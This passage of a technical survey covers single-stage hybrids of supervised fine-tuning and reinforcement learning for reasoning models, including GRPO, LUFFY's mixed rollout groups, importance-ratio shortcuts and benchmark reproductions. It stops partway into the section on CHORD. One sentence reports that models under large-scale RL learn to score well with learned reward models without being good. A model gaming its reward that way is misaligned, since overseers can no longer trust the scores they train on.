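# Single-stage hybrids of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning models

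## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the two-stage pipeline

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually build one from a pretrained model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate full worked solutions from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then trains it on problems whose answers a program can check. A single-stage hybrid does both in one training run. From 2025 on, research groups published such hybrids, including LUFFY, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT, tested them mostly on mathematics, and reported gains over the two-stage pipeline. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that the published baselines were too weak, so it is now unclear how much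 of those gains is real.

The case for a hybrid starts from what each kind of training lacks on its own, and both gaps are visible in the formulas.

### Imitating an expert

SFT needs a set of problems, each paired with an expert trace: a full worked solution by a stronger model, usually DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Write the problem as $x$ and the trace as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ that depends on the problem and on everything earlier in the trace. Training minimizes

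$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the dataset. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the loss sits where the expert does something the model did not expect. In the gradient, the log-probability of every expert token carries the same factor. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write that factor as a constant 1. A filler word and the one decisive substitution in a proof count alike. (Several hybrids change this factor, the token weight.)

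The weakness of SFT is that the expert writes the prefix $y_{<t}$ during training, but the model writes it at test time. If the model makes a sign error in the fourth line, it has to continue a kind of solution that the training data may never contain, in which case no term of the loss trained it on what to write next. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 reduce this problem a little because they contain a lot of backtracking, but they correct DeepSeek-R1's own mistakes, which may differ from those of a much smaller model.

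The gap between expert and learner also matters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, treat SFT as behaviour cloning, the robotics term for copying a demonstrator. They trained small Qwen2.5 base models on human-written solutions to a standard set of competition problems, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score on the matching test fell from 22.6% to 8.0%. They attribute the drop to human writers skipping steps that a small model cannot fill in. Solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model did not help either. The models trained were very small, so the result is stronger evidence that a wide gap between expert and learner is a problem than that SFT is ineffective in general.

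### Practising with a checkable reward

RLVR does without the expert. The model samples its own solutions, called rollouts, and a program extracts the final answer from each and compares it with the known one:

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training maximizes the average reward. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward of 1 as a proof. However, this crude rule is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) avoided learned reward models in its reasoning training because a model under large-scale RL tends to find outputs that score well with such a grader without being good.

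Rollouts from the current model are on-policy data; an expert trace, which comes from somewhere else, is off-policy.

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the current model, frozen for the moment as $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ rollouts. The checker scores them, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each rollout then receives an advantage, its reward minus the group's average:

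$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

If two of eight rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. Huang and colleagues leave out the division because, they argue, it helps when rewards keep growing during training, and a reward of 0 or 1 cannot keep growing. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) also leave it out in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, which introduced LUFFY.

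Every token of a rollout inherits the rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the term

$$J_{i,t}(\theta) = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

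Training maximizes the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group. Because sampling is slow, implementations often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. The importance ratio $\rho$ corrects for this drift, and clipping limits it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling, and a token in a failed rollout stops once its probability falls below 0.8 times that value. A small $\varepsilon$ discards the gradient of many tokens, while a large one can make training unstable. The first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used a very large value, $\varepsilon = 10$. The full GRPO objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model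 (the KL term), which Yan and colleagues set to zero.

Papers in this literature also often refer to entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It is defined as $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, summed over all possible next tokens $v$. RL tends to lower entropy because it moves probability towards solutions that already work. When entropy gets close to zero, the eight rollouts are nearly identical, and the model no longer explores other solutions.

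### When all eight rollouts fail

Because the advantage is relative to the group, everything depends on the group being mixed.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Group average | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none present |

In the top row, all eight rollouts have reward 0, so the average is 0 and each reward minus the average is also 0. The update multiplies each token's gradient by this difference, so the problem contributes nothing to the change in the model, even though the run generated eight long solutions to it. The bottom row also contributes nothing, but there the model had little left to learn. The missing update matters more in the top row because the model could learn the most from those problems.

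It is also common on hard data. A model that solves a given problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). At 0.1%, the figure is above 99%. One remedy, dynamic sampling, keeps only problems with mixed results. This saves computation, but the model still doesn't learn the hard problems. In an extreme case, Yan and colleagues could train Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, with ordinary on-policy RL only on simplified problem sets.

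SFT can still train the model on problems it never solves, where RL stalls, because an expert trace gives a gradient on every token whether or not the model could have produced it. But SFT doesn't train on the model's own attempts, and Wang and colleagues add that it suppresses exploration once the model has surpassed the demonstrations.

### The two-stage pipeline

Models are usually trained with SFT first and RL afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 made this sequence famous, but its report also contains the best-known argument that SFT is dispensable. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its pretrained base model, with no SFT. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

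DeepSeek therefore began training DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on a few thousand curated examples, the "cold start", and followed it with GRPO on checkable problems. It then ran another round of SFT on a large set of filtered outputs and general material, and a final RL stage that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the clearest documentation of a reasoning recipe, and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models mirrored it. The hybrid literature calls the first two stages the two-stage pipeline, or SFT-then-RL, usually with DeepSeek-R1's own traces as the SFT data.

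Whether the SFT stage is needed depends a good deal on the starting model. DeepSeek's very large base model did not need it. For a model that seldom gets an answer right, SFT raises the success rate, so that from its first step RL has groups of sampled answers that include both right and wrong ones.

### Why researchers wanted to merge the stages

Most of the motivation for hybrids came from two findings in early 2025, one about the limits of what RL can achieve and the other about the quality of what SFT teaches.

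*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained by RL, on six mathematics benchmarks as well as code and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time almost always fails at $k = 1$ but almost always succeeds at $k = 256$, so pass@k at large $k$ measures which problems a model can solve at all. The RL models scored higher in every comparison at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256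 fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether base models only guess their way to right answers when they get hundreds of tries. They read by hand the solutions to grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems. The same was true of 5 of 6 harder AIME problems, a tiny sample. They also found that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. Unlike the RL model, a model distilled through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a pass@k curve above the base model's throughout. These results led to an interpretation often repeated in work on hybrids, that RL sharpens abilities the base model already has and expert traces add new ones. Yan and colleagues use this limit on RL to argue for LUFFY.

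Later work supports the claim as a general tendency but not as an absolute rule. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeats the result on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL narrows the range of solvable problems early in training but can widen it if training goes on long enough. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides the most useful correction by tracking individual problems through training. Some problems the model could not solve at the start became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total hid the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still treats shrinkage as a problem to diagnose and fix. RL without outside help probably does mostly redistribute probability among solutions the model could already sample, but the claim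 that it can do nothing else is no longer tenable.

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) drew 256 samples per problem from base, RL, SFT and SFT-then-RL models at three sizes, grouped solutions with similar wording, and counted the distinct groups. RL sharply cut the number of distinct wrong solutions and also trimmed the number of right ones, which would explain the crossover in pass@k. SFT added distinct right solutions and kept the wrong ones. They also split the solutions into sentences and mapped how often each kind of step recurs. RL made the concentration on a few steps about 2.5 times steeper, while SFT reduced the steepness to about a third of its original value. The models were public ones from different developers, trained on different data, so the comparison between SFT and RL also reflects other differences in training recipe.

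The second finding, from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), is that RL helps a model handle changed rules, while SFT makes it worse at them. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it with different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers into 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used left and right. RL raised success on the changed card game from 11.5% to 15.0%, and SFT cut it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT cut it to 1.3%.

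The same paper reports two results that are quoted less often. Chu and colleagues started RL from an SFT checkpoint, and when they tried the card game without one, all runs failed because the base model's rambling output gave the checker nothing to score. They also found that RL could not restore performance on the changed rules after too much SFT. Their evidence therefore supports a short SFT stage before RL rather than a long one.

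Chu and colleagues also did not use long reasoning traces, so their study provides little evidence about SFT on such data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on some 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified traces. After one pass over the data, they saw the familiar pattern of better mathematics and little or no transfer. Over eight passes, performance on several other subjects dipped, recovered and ended above the starting point. Scores rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. The gain depended on the data, since training on solutions from the NuminaMath collection lowered the science score to 38.4%. As their reasoning improved, the models also became easier to talk into giving harmful answers.

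Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to a different unfairness in the comparison. SFT usually trains on one solution per problem, compared with eight for RL. When they trained SFT on about 138,000 solutions, as many as RL had used, it matched RL on tasks outside mathematics, and with the best mixture of sources it did better. This gives little reason to drop RL, because nine tenths of the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL.

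If expert traces widen what a model can do and RL then sharpens it, the two-stage pipeline already exploits both effects, as Matsutani and colleagues conclude. The case for merging the stages therefore needs a narrower argument. A separate SFT stage trains on every problem, including those the model can already solve, and must stop before it does damage. A merged run can use expert traces only on problems where the model's own rollouts fail. Against this, Limozin and colleagues point out that a model fresh from SFT earns frequent rewards from the first RL step, whereas a hybrid has to acquire and refine skills at the same time, with little signal early on. Experiments are needed to determine whether this drawback outweighs the benefit of using expert traces selectively.

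### The shared test bed

Most experiments on that question use the setup that Yan and colleagues assembled for LUFFY, which ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT later adopted. The model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is easier to improve with RL because its pretraining leaned heavily on mathematics. Some papers add Llama-3.1-8B as a harder test. The training data, OpenR1-Math-46k-8192, began as 94,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Yan and colleagues removed traces that were longer than 8,192 tokens or whose answers an automatic checker rejected, which left about 46,000 problems with one trace each. The filter also removed the problems that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve correctly within that length. RL uses 8 rollouts per problem, and in LUFFY one of the eight is the expert trace.

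Six benchmarks measure mathematics: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Three more are out-of-distribution, meaning they cover subjects absent from the training data. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro has academic questions across many fields. All three are multiple-choice, and the evaluators shuffle the options in case the model has memorized their original order.

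Pass@1 here means scoring one sampled answer per problem. For AIME and AMC, which are small, papers report avg@32, the average share correct when the model answers each problem 32 times. Both estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds, whereas pass@32 credits a problem if any of 32 attempts works. The repetition matters because an AIME year has only 30 problems. With one attempt per problem, random sampling alone can produce a standard error of up to 9 points, and 32 attempts reduce that to at most 1.6. Repeated attempts don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few problems or from differences between training runs.

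### Four ways to mix

Hybrids differ mainly in how the expert trace enters the run.

- LUFFY places it in the group of rollouts, where it receives a reward and an advantage like any other solution.
- SRFT leaves the rollouts alone and adds the SFT loss to the RL loss within each batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the opening part of a trace and lets it write the rest.
- HPT looks at how many rollouts succeeded on a problem and applies either imitation or RL to it accordingly.

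## Adding expert traces to the group of rollouts

LUFFY adds an expert trace to each group of rollouts, which gives GRPO a correct solution to learn from when all of the model's own rollouts for a problem fail. It otherwise stays close to ordinary GRPO. Yan and colleagues released the method in April 2025 and published it at NeurIPS later that year.

### One group, one average, one update

For each problem, a training step goes like this:

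1. The current model writes seven rollouts, and the checker gives each a reward of 0 or 1.
2. The expert trace joins the group as its eighth member. Its reward is always 1, because the training data contain only traces with correct answers.
3. Each member's advantage is its reward minus the average of all eight rewards.
4. The model takes a gradient step on one objective that covers all eight solutions.

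With $r_*$ for the reward of the expert trace and $r_1, \dots, r_7$ for those of the rollouts, the advantage of any member $k$ is

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{8}\Big(r_* + \sum_{i=1}^{7} r_i\Big).$$

If all seven rollouts fail, the average reward is 0.125, so the expert trace gets an advantage of +0.875 and each rollout gets −0.125. The update raises the probability of the expert's tokens and slightly lowers that of the seven failures, whereas plain GRPO would do neither. If six of the seven succeed, the average is 0.875, so the expert trace and the six correct rollouts each get +0.125, and the failure gets −0.875. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

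| Correct rollouts out of 7 | Advantage of the expert trace and of each correct rollout | Advantage of each failed rollout | Expert's share of the positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 100% |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 6 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 14% |
| 7 | 0 | none present | none |

With $s$ correct rollouts, the expert's advantage is $(7-s)/8$. On a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, this averages $0.875(1-p)$, which is 0.70 at a success rate of 20% and about 0.18 at 80%. Imitation therefore weakens as the model improves, without a tuned schedule. The model's own correct solutions also make up a growing share of the positive signal, as the last column shows. In SFT, a trace keeps a factor of 1 however well the model already solves the problem.

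The expert trace's influence fades separately for each problem. If the model still fails a problem at step 500, the expert trace for that problem gets the full advantage of +0.875, and if the model forgets how to solve a problem, the guidance returns. In Yan and colleagues' training curves, reward dips at first while the model's solutions lengthen towards the expert's, then rises above that of plain RL. This pattern is consistent with a run that begins mostly as imitation.

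Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, use the same mixed group alongside their separate SFT loss. They argue that a high-reward trace raises the advantage of the whole group and so encourages exploration. But a correct trace raises the group's average reward, which lowers each rollout's advantage or leaves it unchanged, so any benefit has to come from the trace itself. For example, if three of seven rollouts are correct, the successes get +0.57 and the failures −0.43 without the expert trace, and +0.5 and −0.5 with it.

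*From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a stored successful attempt only when every rollout in the group has failed. The stored attempt then replaces one of the failed rollouts. In a group of eight, this gives the same advantages as LUFFY's top row, +0.875 for the successful attempt and −0.125 for each failed rollout, but a single successful rollout turns imitation off. LUFFY reduces imitation more gradually as more rollouts succeed, but it gives up one rollout on every problem, including easy ones.

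### Setting the expert's probability to 1

The seven rollouts come from the model itself, so their importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the one in GRPO. The expert trace $y^*$ comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose token probabilities are written $\pi_\phi$, and in theory its ratio should have those in the denominator. The mixed objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{mix}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{t} \mathrm{CLIP}(\rho_{i,t}, A_i) + \sum_{t} \mathrm{CLIP}(\hat\rho_t, A_*)\Big], \qquad \hat\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})}{\pi_\phi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})},$$

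where $\mathrm{CLIP}(\rho, A)$ stands for GRPO's clipped term and $Z$ is the number of tokens in the whole group. (The final version of LUFFY drops the clipping and reshapes $\hat\rho_t$.) Because the average runs over tokens, a long solution counts for more than a short one. In their cost estimate for LUFFY, Limozin and colleagues assume 2,200 tokens for an average rollout and 4,200 for an average trace. At those lengths the expert writes one eighth of the solutions but about 21% of the tokens.

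In practice LUFFY never computes $\pi_\phi$. It sets the expert's probability to 1 for every token, so the "ratio" is just the model's own probability of that token. Fu and colleagues do the same, explaining that the expert and the learner may tokenize text differently, in which case their per-token probabilities can't be compared directly, and that the shortcut works with any existing collection of traces. In October 2026, Zhong, Yang and colleagues still called this standard practice in *MOER*.

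The shortcut has a large effect on what the model learns from a trace. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, an expert token with probability $p$ gets a weight of $A_*\,p$, compared with 1 in SFT. At $p = 0.9$ the difference is small. At $p = 0.01$, the SFT weight is more than a hundred times larger, even with the expert's advantage at its maximum. These improbable tokens are where the expert does something the model would not have done, which was the reason for using an expert. LUFFY's policy shaping is meant to restore some of their weight.

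This also means that imitation may not fade steadily. The advantage falls as the model improves, but $p$ rises as the model learns the trace. A token whose $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the advantage drops from 0.875 to 0.5 ends up with about five times its original weight.

Compared with the correct ratio, the shortcut multiplies each token's weight by $\pi_\phi$. The error is small where DeepSeek-R1 was nearly certain and large where it hesitated between several continuations. Averaged over the next tokens $v$ that the expert might have written at some point in the trace, and with the advantage held fixed, the gradient becomes

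$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\phi}\big[A_*\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(v)\big] = A_*\nabla_\theta\sum_v \pi_\phi(v)\,\pi_\theta(v).$$

The sum on the right is the probability that the expert and the model, sampling independently, pick the same next token. So the expert term is a greedier form of imitation than SFT. If the expert splits 60 to 40 between two continuations, the best model under SFT reproduces that split, while this objective is highest when the model puts all its probability on the first. That probably contributes to the loss of entropy that Zhong and colleagues identify as a key problem of the bare mixed objective.

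Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL-PLUS* that using the true ratio also causes problems. If the current model gives a token probability 0.5 and the expert gave it 0.001, the ratio is 500, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Their method instead divides by the average of the expert's probability and the old model's, which keeps the ratio below about 2 as long as the current model stays near the old one. Because the expert's probability is unknown, they estimate it using an equal mix of the old model's distribution and a uniform one.

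Two other methods are simpler. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions in several steps, also adds one expert attempt to each group but keeps the old model's probability in the denominator, as if the model had written the attempt itself. The ratio is then 1 at the first gradient step, so every expert token gets the weight $A_*$ and the expert term amounts to SFT scaled by the advantage. Dong and colleagues show that this substitution is biased too. In *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), the model writes the guided solutions itself, with worked examples in its prompt, so their probabilities are available. The drawback is that no stronger model writes the solutions.

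### What remains of the convergence theorem

Yan and colleagues support the mixed group with a convergence theorem. It concerns gradient ascent on an objective $J$ in which an importance weight $w$ multiplies each sampled gradient. Assume that $J$ is smooth with constant $L$, that no sampled gradient is longer than $\sigma$, and that all weights lie between two positive bounds $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$. With a suitable step size, $K$ steps from the starting point $\theta_0$ then satisfy

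$$\min_{k<K}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 \ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)\big)\,\overline{w}}{K\,\underline{w}}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is an optimal model. Somewhere along the run the gradient gets small, and four times as many steps halve the bound.

The proof requires the weighted gradient to point, on average, in the same direction as the true gradient. A correct importance ratio ensures this because it reduces the weight of solutions that the expert produces more often than the model does, but setting the denominator to 1 removes that guarantee. For example, two equally likely samples with gradients +3 and −2 have an average gradient of +0.5. Weights of 0.1 and 1 satisfy the theorem's bounds but change the average to −0.85, which moves the model in the wrong direction. The published proof does not account for this because it takes the weight outside the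 average, as if it were unrelated to the gradient. In LUFFY the two are closely related, since the weight is the model's probability of the same token whose gradient it scales.

The bound is loose even where it applies. If the model assigns some expert tokens a probability of 0.0001, the factor $\sqrt{\overline{w}/\underline{w}}$ is already 100. A small gradient is also a weak definition of success for this kind of training, because a model that never solves a problem has a gradient of almost zero too.

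LUFFY's guarantee is weaker than the word suggests, but part of it holds. The expert's ratio never exceeds 1, so no single expert token can blow up an update. In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) likewise find that a constant denominator makes the gradient steadier but much more biased, and consider it not fully justified in theory. (They say the same of SFT's implicit choice, the model's own current probability.) The bias is also proportional to the expert's advantage, so it disappears on problems that the model always solves. A run may well settle, but at a compromise between earning reward and agreeing with DeepSeek-R1, and no theorem establishes how good that compromise is, so the case for LUFFY has to rest on experiments.

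### The gain over plain reinforcement learning

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1 across the six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5 for Yan and colleagues' own on-policy run with the same data and reward. This 4.6-point gain measures the method better than the 6.4 points in their abstract, because the larger figure compares LUFFY with the best earlier RL model, which another group trained on different data. Scores rose from 46.8 to 57.2 on OlympiadBench and from 15.3 to 23.1 on AIME 2025, but fell from 39.3 to 37.5 on Minerva.

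The mixed group does not deserve all the credit. Without policy shaping and the removal of clipping it scored 44.4, slightly below plain RL.

Lv and colleagues later trained both methods again as baselines for HPT, on two of the same models:

| Model | Who ran it | Plain RL | LUFFY | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yan and colleagues | 45.5 | 50.1 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Lv and colleagues | 43.1 | 49.8 | +6.7 |
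| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yan and colleagues | 30.0 | 38.0 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Lv and colleagues | 34.0 | 34.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | Yan and colleagues | 35.2 | 40.7 | +5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yan and colleagues | 9.6 | 13.2 | +3.6 |

The second group reproduced the gain on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model but found almost no gain on the small model. Limozin and colleagues, who rewrote LUFFY in a newer version of its training framework, reached only 46.3 on the 7-billion-parameter model. They ran it once and did not train a plain RL model for comparison, so their figure casts doubt on the reported 50.1 but does not establish LUFFY's true margin over plain RL. Yan and colleagues report that their result is statistically significant, but their test resamples the benchmark problems, so it does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

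Evidence from other set-ups suggests a limited benefit. *BREAD* (2025) added the complete expert trace as an extra rollout for every problem while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Accuracy was noticeably higher than with plain GRPO, but lower than when the model continued from part of a trace. The researchers suspect that a small model has trouble imitating the full reasoning of a much larger one. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, seeding groups with a handful of expert attempts worked better than SFT on the same attempts.

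### Where plain RL collapses

In the LUFFY paper, Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with both plain RL and LUFFY. They built two training sets from problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, using the length of its solution to measure difficulty. The Easy set has 7,300 problems with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, and the Hard set has 25,400 with solutions of up to 4,000. Both methods learned on the Easy set, but on the Hard set the training reward of plain RL collapsed to zero while LUFFY's kept rising.

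Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the rollouts almost never succeeding, which leaves nothing to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation. The Hard set has no lower limit on length, so about 29% of it consists of the Easy problems, on which plain RL could learn. A group of eight failures also leaves the model unchanged. That can keep the reward low, but for it to fall, some updates must have made the model worse. In this experiment, the expert trace probably both provides a signal on problems the model cannot solve and gives some protection against an unstable run.

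LUFFY also did not turn Llama into a strong reasoner. The version in the table above, trained on the Easy set, averaged 13.2. When Limozin and colleagues trained Llama with LUFFY on the full 46,000 problems, using a more demanding prompt, the training reward stayed largely flat for 500 steps and never passed 30%. Their model averaged 14.4 on five of the benchmarks, close to the 15.8 average of Yan and colleagues' scores on the same five.

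Limozin and colleagues blame dilution, because the one useful solution in each group shares the update with rollouts that earn little or no reward. The token weights may be a further cause. Much of a DeepSeek-R1 trace is improbable to a model with little mathematical training, and a denominator of 1 gives improbable tokens the least weight. Policy shaping reduces this effect, but evidently not enough to make up for Llama's limited mathematical training.

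### Limits of the original tests

Yan and colleagues list three limits: they trained only models of at most 8 billion parameters, only on mathematics with checkable answers, and with only one expert trace per problem. Others have since gone somewhat beyond these limits. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, used LUFFY as a baseline on programming tasks, where a program can still check the result.

Yan and colleagues suggest extending the method to several traces per problem, perhaps from different teachers. With four traces and four failed rollouts, each trace gets an advantage of +0.5 and each rollout −0.5. Compared with one trace and seven failed rollouts, the total positive advantage on expert solutions rises from 0.875 to 2, the penalty on each failure quadruples, and the model has four attempts of its own to learn from instead of seven.

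## Adding imitation as a weighted second loss

An expert trace can join a group of rollouts only if it solves the same problem as they do. A hybrid can avoid this restriction by leaving GRPO's groups alone and computing the SFT loss on a separate batch of traces:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + c\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta).$$

Every expert token then keeps the log-probability gradient it has in SFT, multiplied by $c$. This doesn't require knowing or guessing the expert's own probabilities, but it does require choosing $c$. In LUFFY, the advantage reduces imitation on problems the model already solves, but nothing in this formula does.

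### The plain sum

The simplest choice is $c = 1$. Yan and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a baseline for LUFFY. For each problem, they computed the RL loss on seven rollouts and the SFT loss on one expert trace, and they trained for 500 steps. The model averaged 40.1 on the six mathematics benchmarks, below both RL alone (45.5) and SFT alone (44.1). It trailed RL by 12.3 points on AMC and slightly outperformed it only on AIME 2025.

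Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, repeated the comparison on three other models. They trained on 8,500 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset, with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Training on the summed loss scored between SFT and RL on all three models.

| Model | Who ran it | SFT alone | RL alone | SFT, then RL | Plain sum |
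|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yan and colleagues | 44.1 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chen and colleagues | 27.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Chen and colleagues | 18.3 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Chen and colleagues | 37.6 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 40.1 |

In the preliminary experiment that led to SRFT, however, Fu and colleagues found that training on both losses at once was more efficient than SFT followed by RL. They used the same model and training data as Yan and colleagues, so neither can explain the disagreement.

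Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the two groups made different comparisons. A summed run could reach a given score sooner than a two-stage run and still end up below RL alone. But the LUFFY experiments also contradict the efficiency claim. The summed run took 1,064 GPU-hours and scored 40.1, while the two-stage run took 1,040 and scored 48.2. Yan and colleagues attribute the compute use to very long rollouts, which the model learned to produce from the traces. Measuring efficiency in training steps misses this, since a step with long rollouts counts the same as a step with short ones.

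The learning rate may matter more. When Yan and colleagues ran SFT alone, they made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. Their summed run used the RL learning rate of 10⁻⁶, fifty times lower, and at 128 problems per step it went through the traces only about 1.4 times. So the model may have imitated the expert enough to write at the same length but not enough to reason as accurately. This would explain why the summed run scored below both SFT alone and RL alone, while a simple compromise between the two would not explain it.

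A weight of 1 can also give quite different amounts of imitation in different implementations, because they normalize the RL loss differently. Some implementations of GRPO divide the loss by the length of each rollout, others by the number of tokens in the batch or by a constant, and each choice changes the size of the RL gradient relative to the SFT gradient. It therefore helps to log the two gradient norms separately before drawing conclusions about a particular $c$.

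Even so, a weight near 1 is probably too high for most runs. The advantages within a group sum to zero, so the RL gradients for anything all eight rollouts share largely cancel. The SFT gradients don't cancel this way, because every expert token moves the model towards the expert. When all eight rollouts succeed, only the SFT gradient remains, so the model keeps learning to copy DeepSeek-R1 on a problem it can already solve.

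A constant weight also changes where training ends. The summed loss is at its minimum where the two gradients cancel, and the reward is highest there only if the expert's way of writing is also the best way for the smaller model to earn reward. Otherwise, the model loses some accuracy by staying close to the traces.

### A weight that declines during training

CHORD, a method from Alibaba, changes the balance as training goes on. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, write the loss as

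$$L(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) + \mu\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta), \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1.$$

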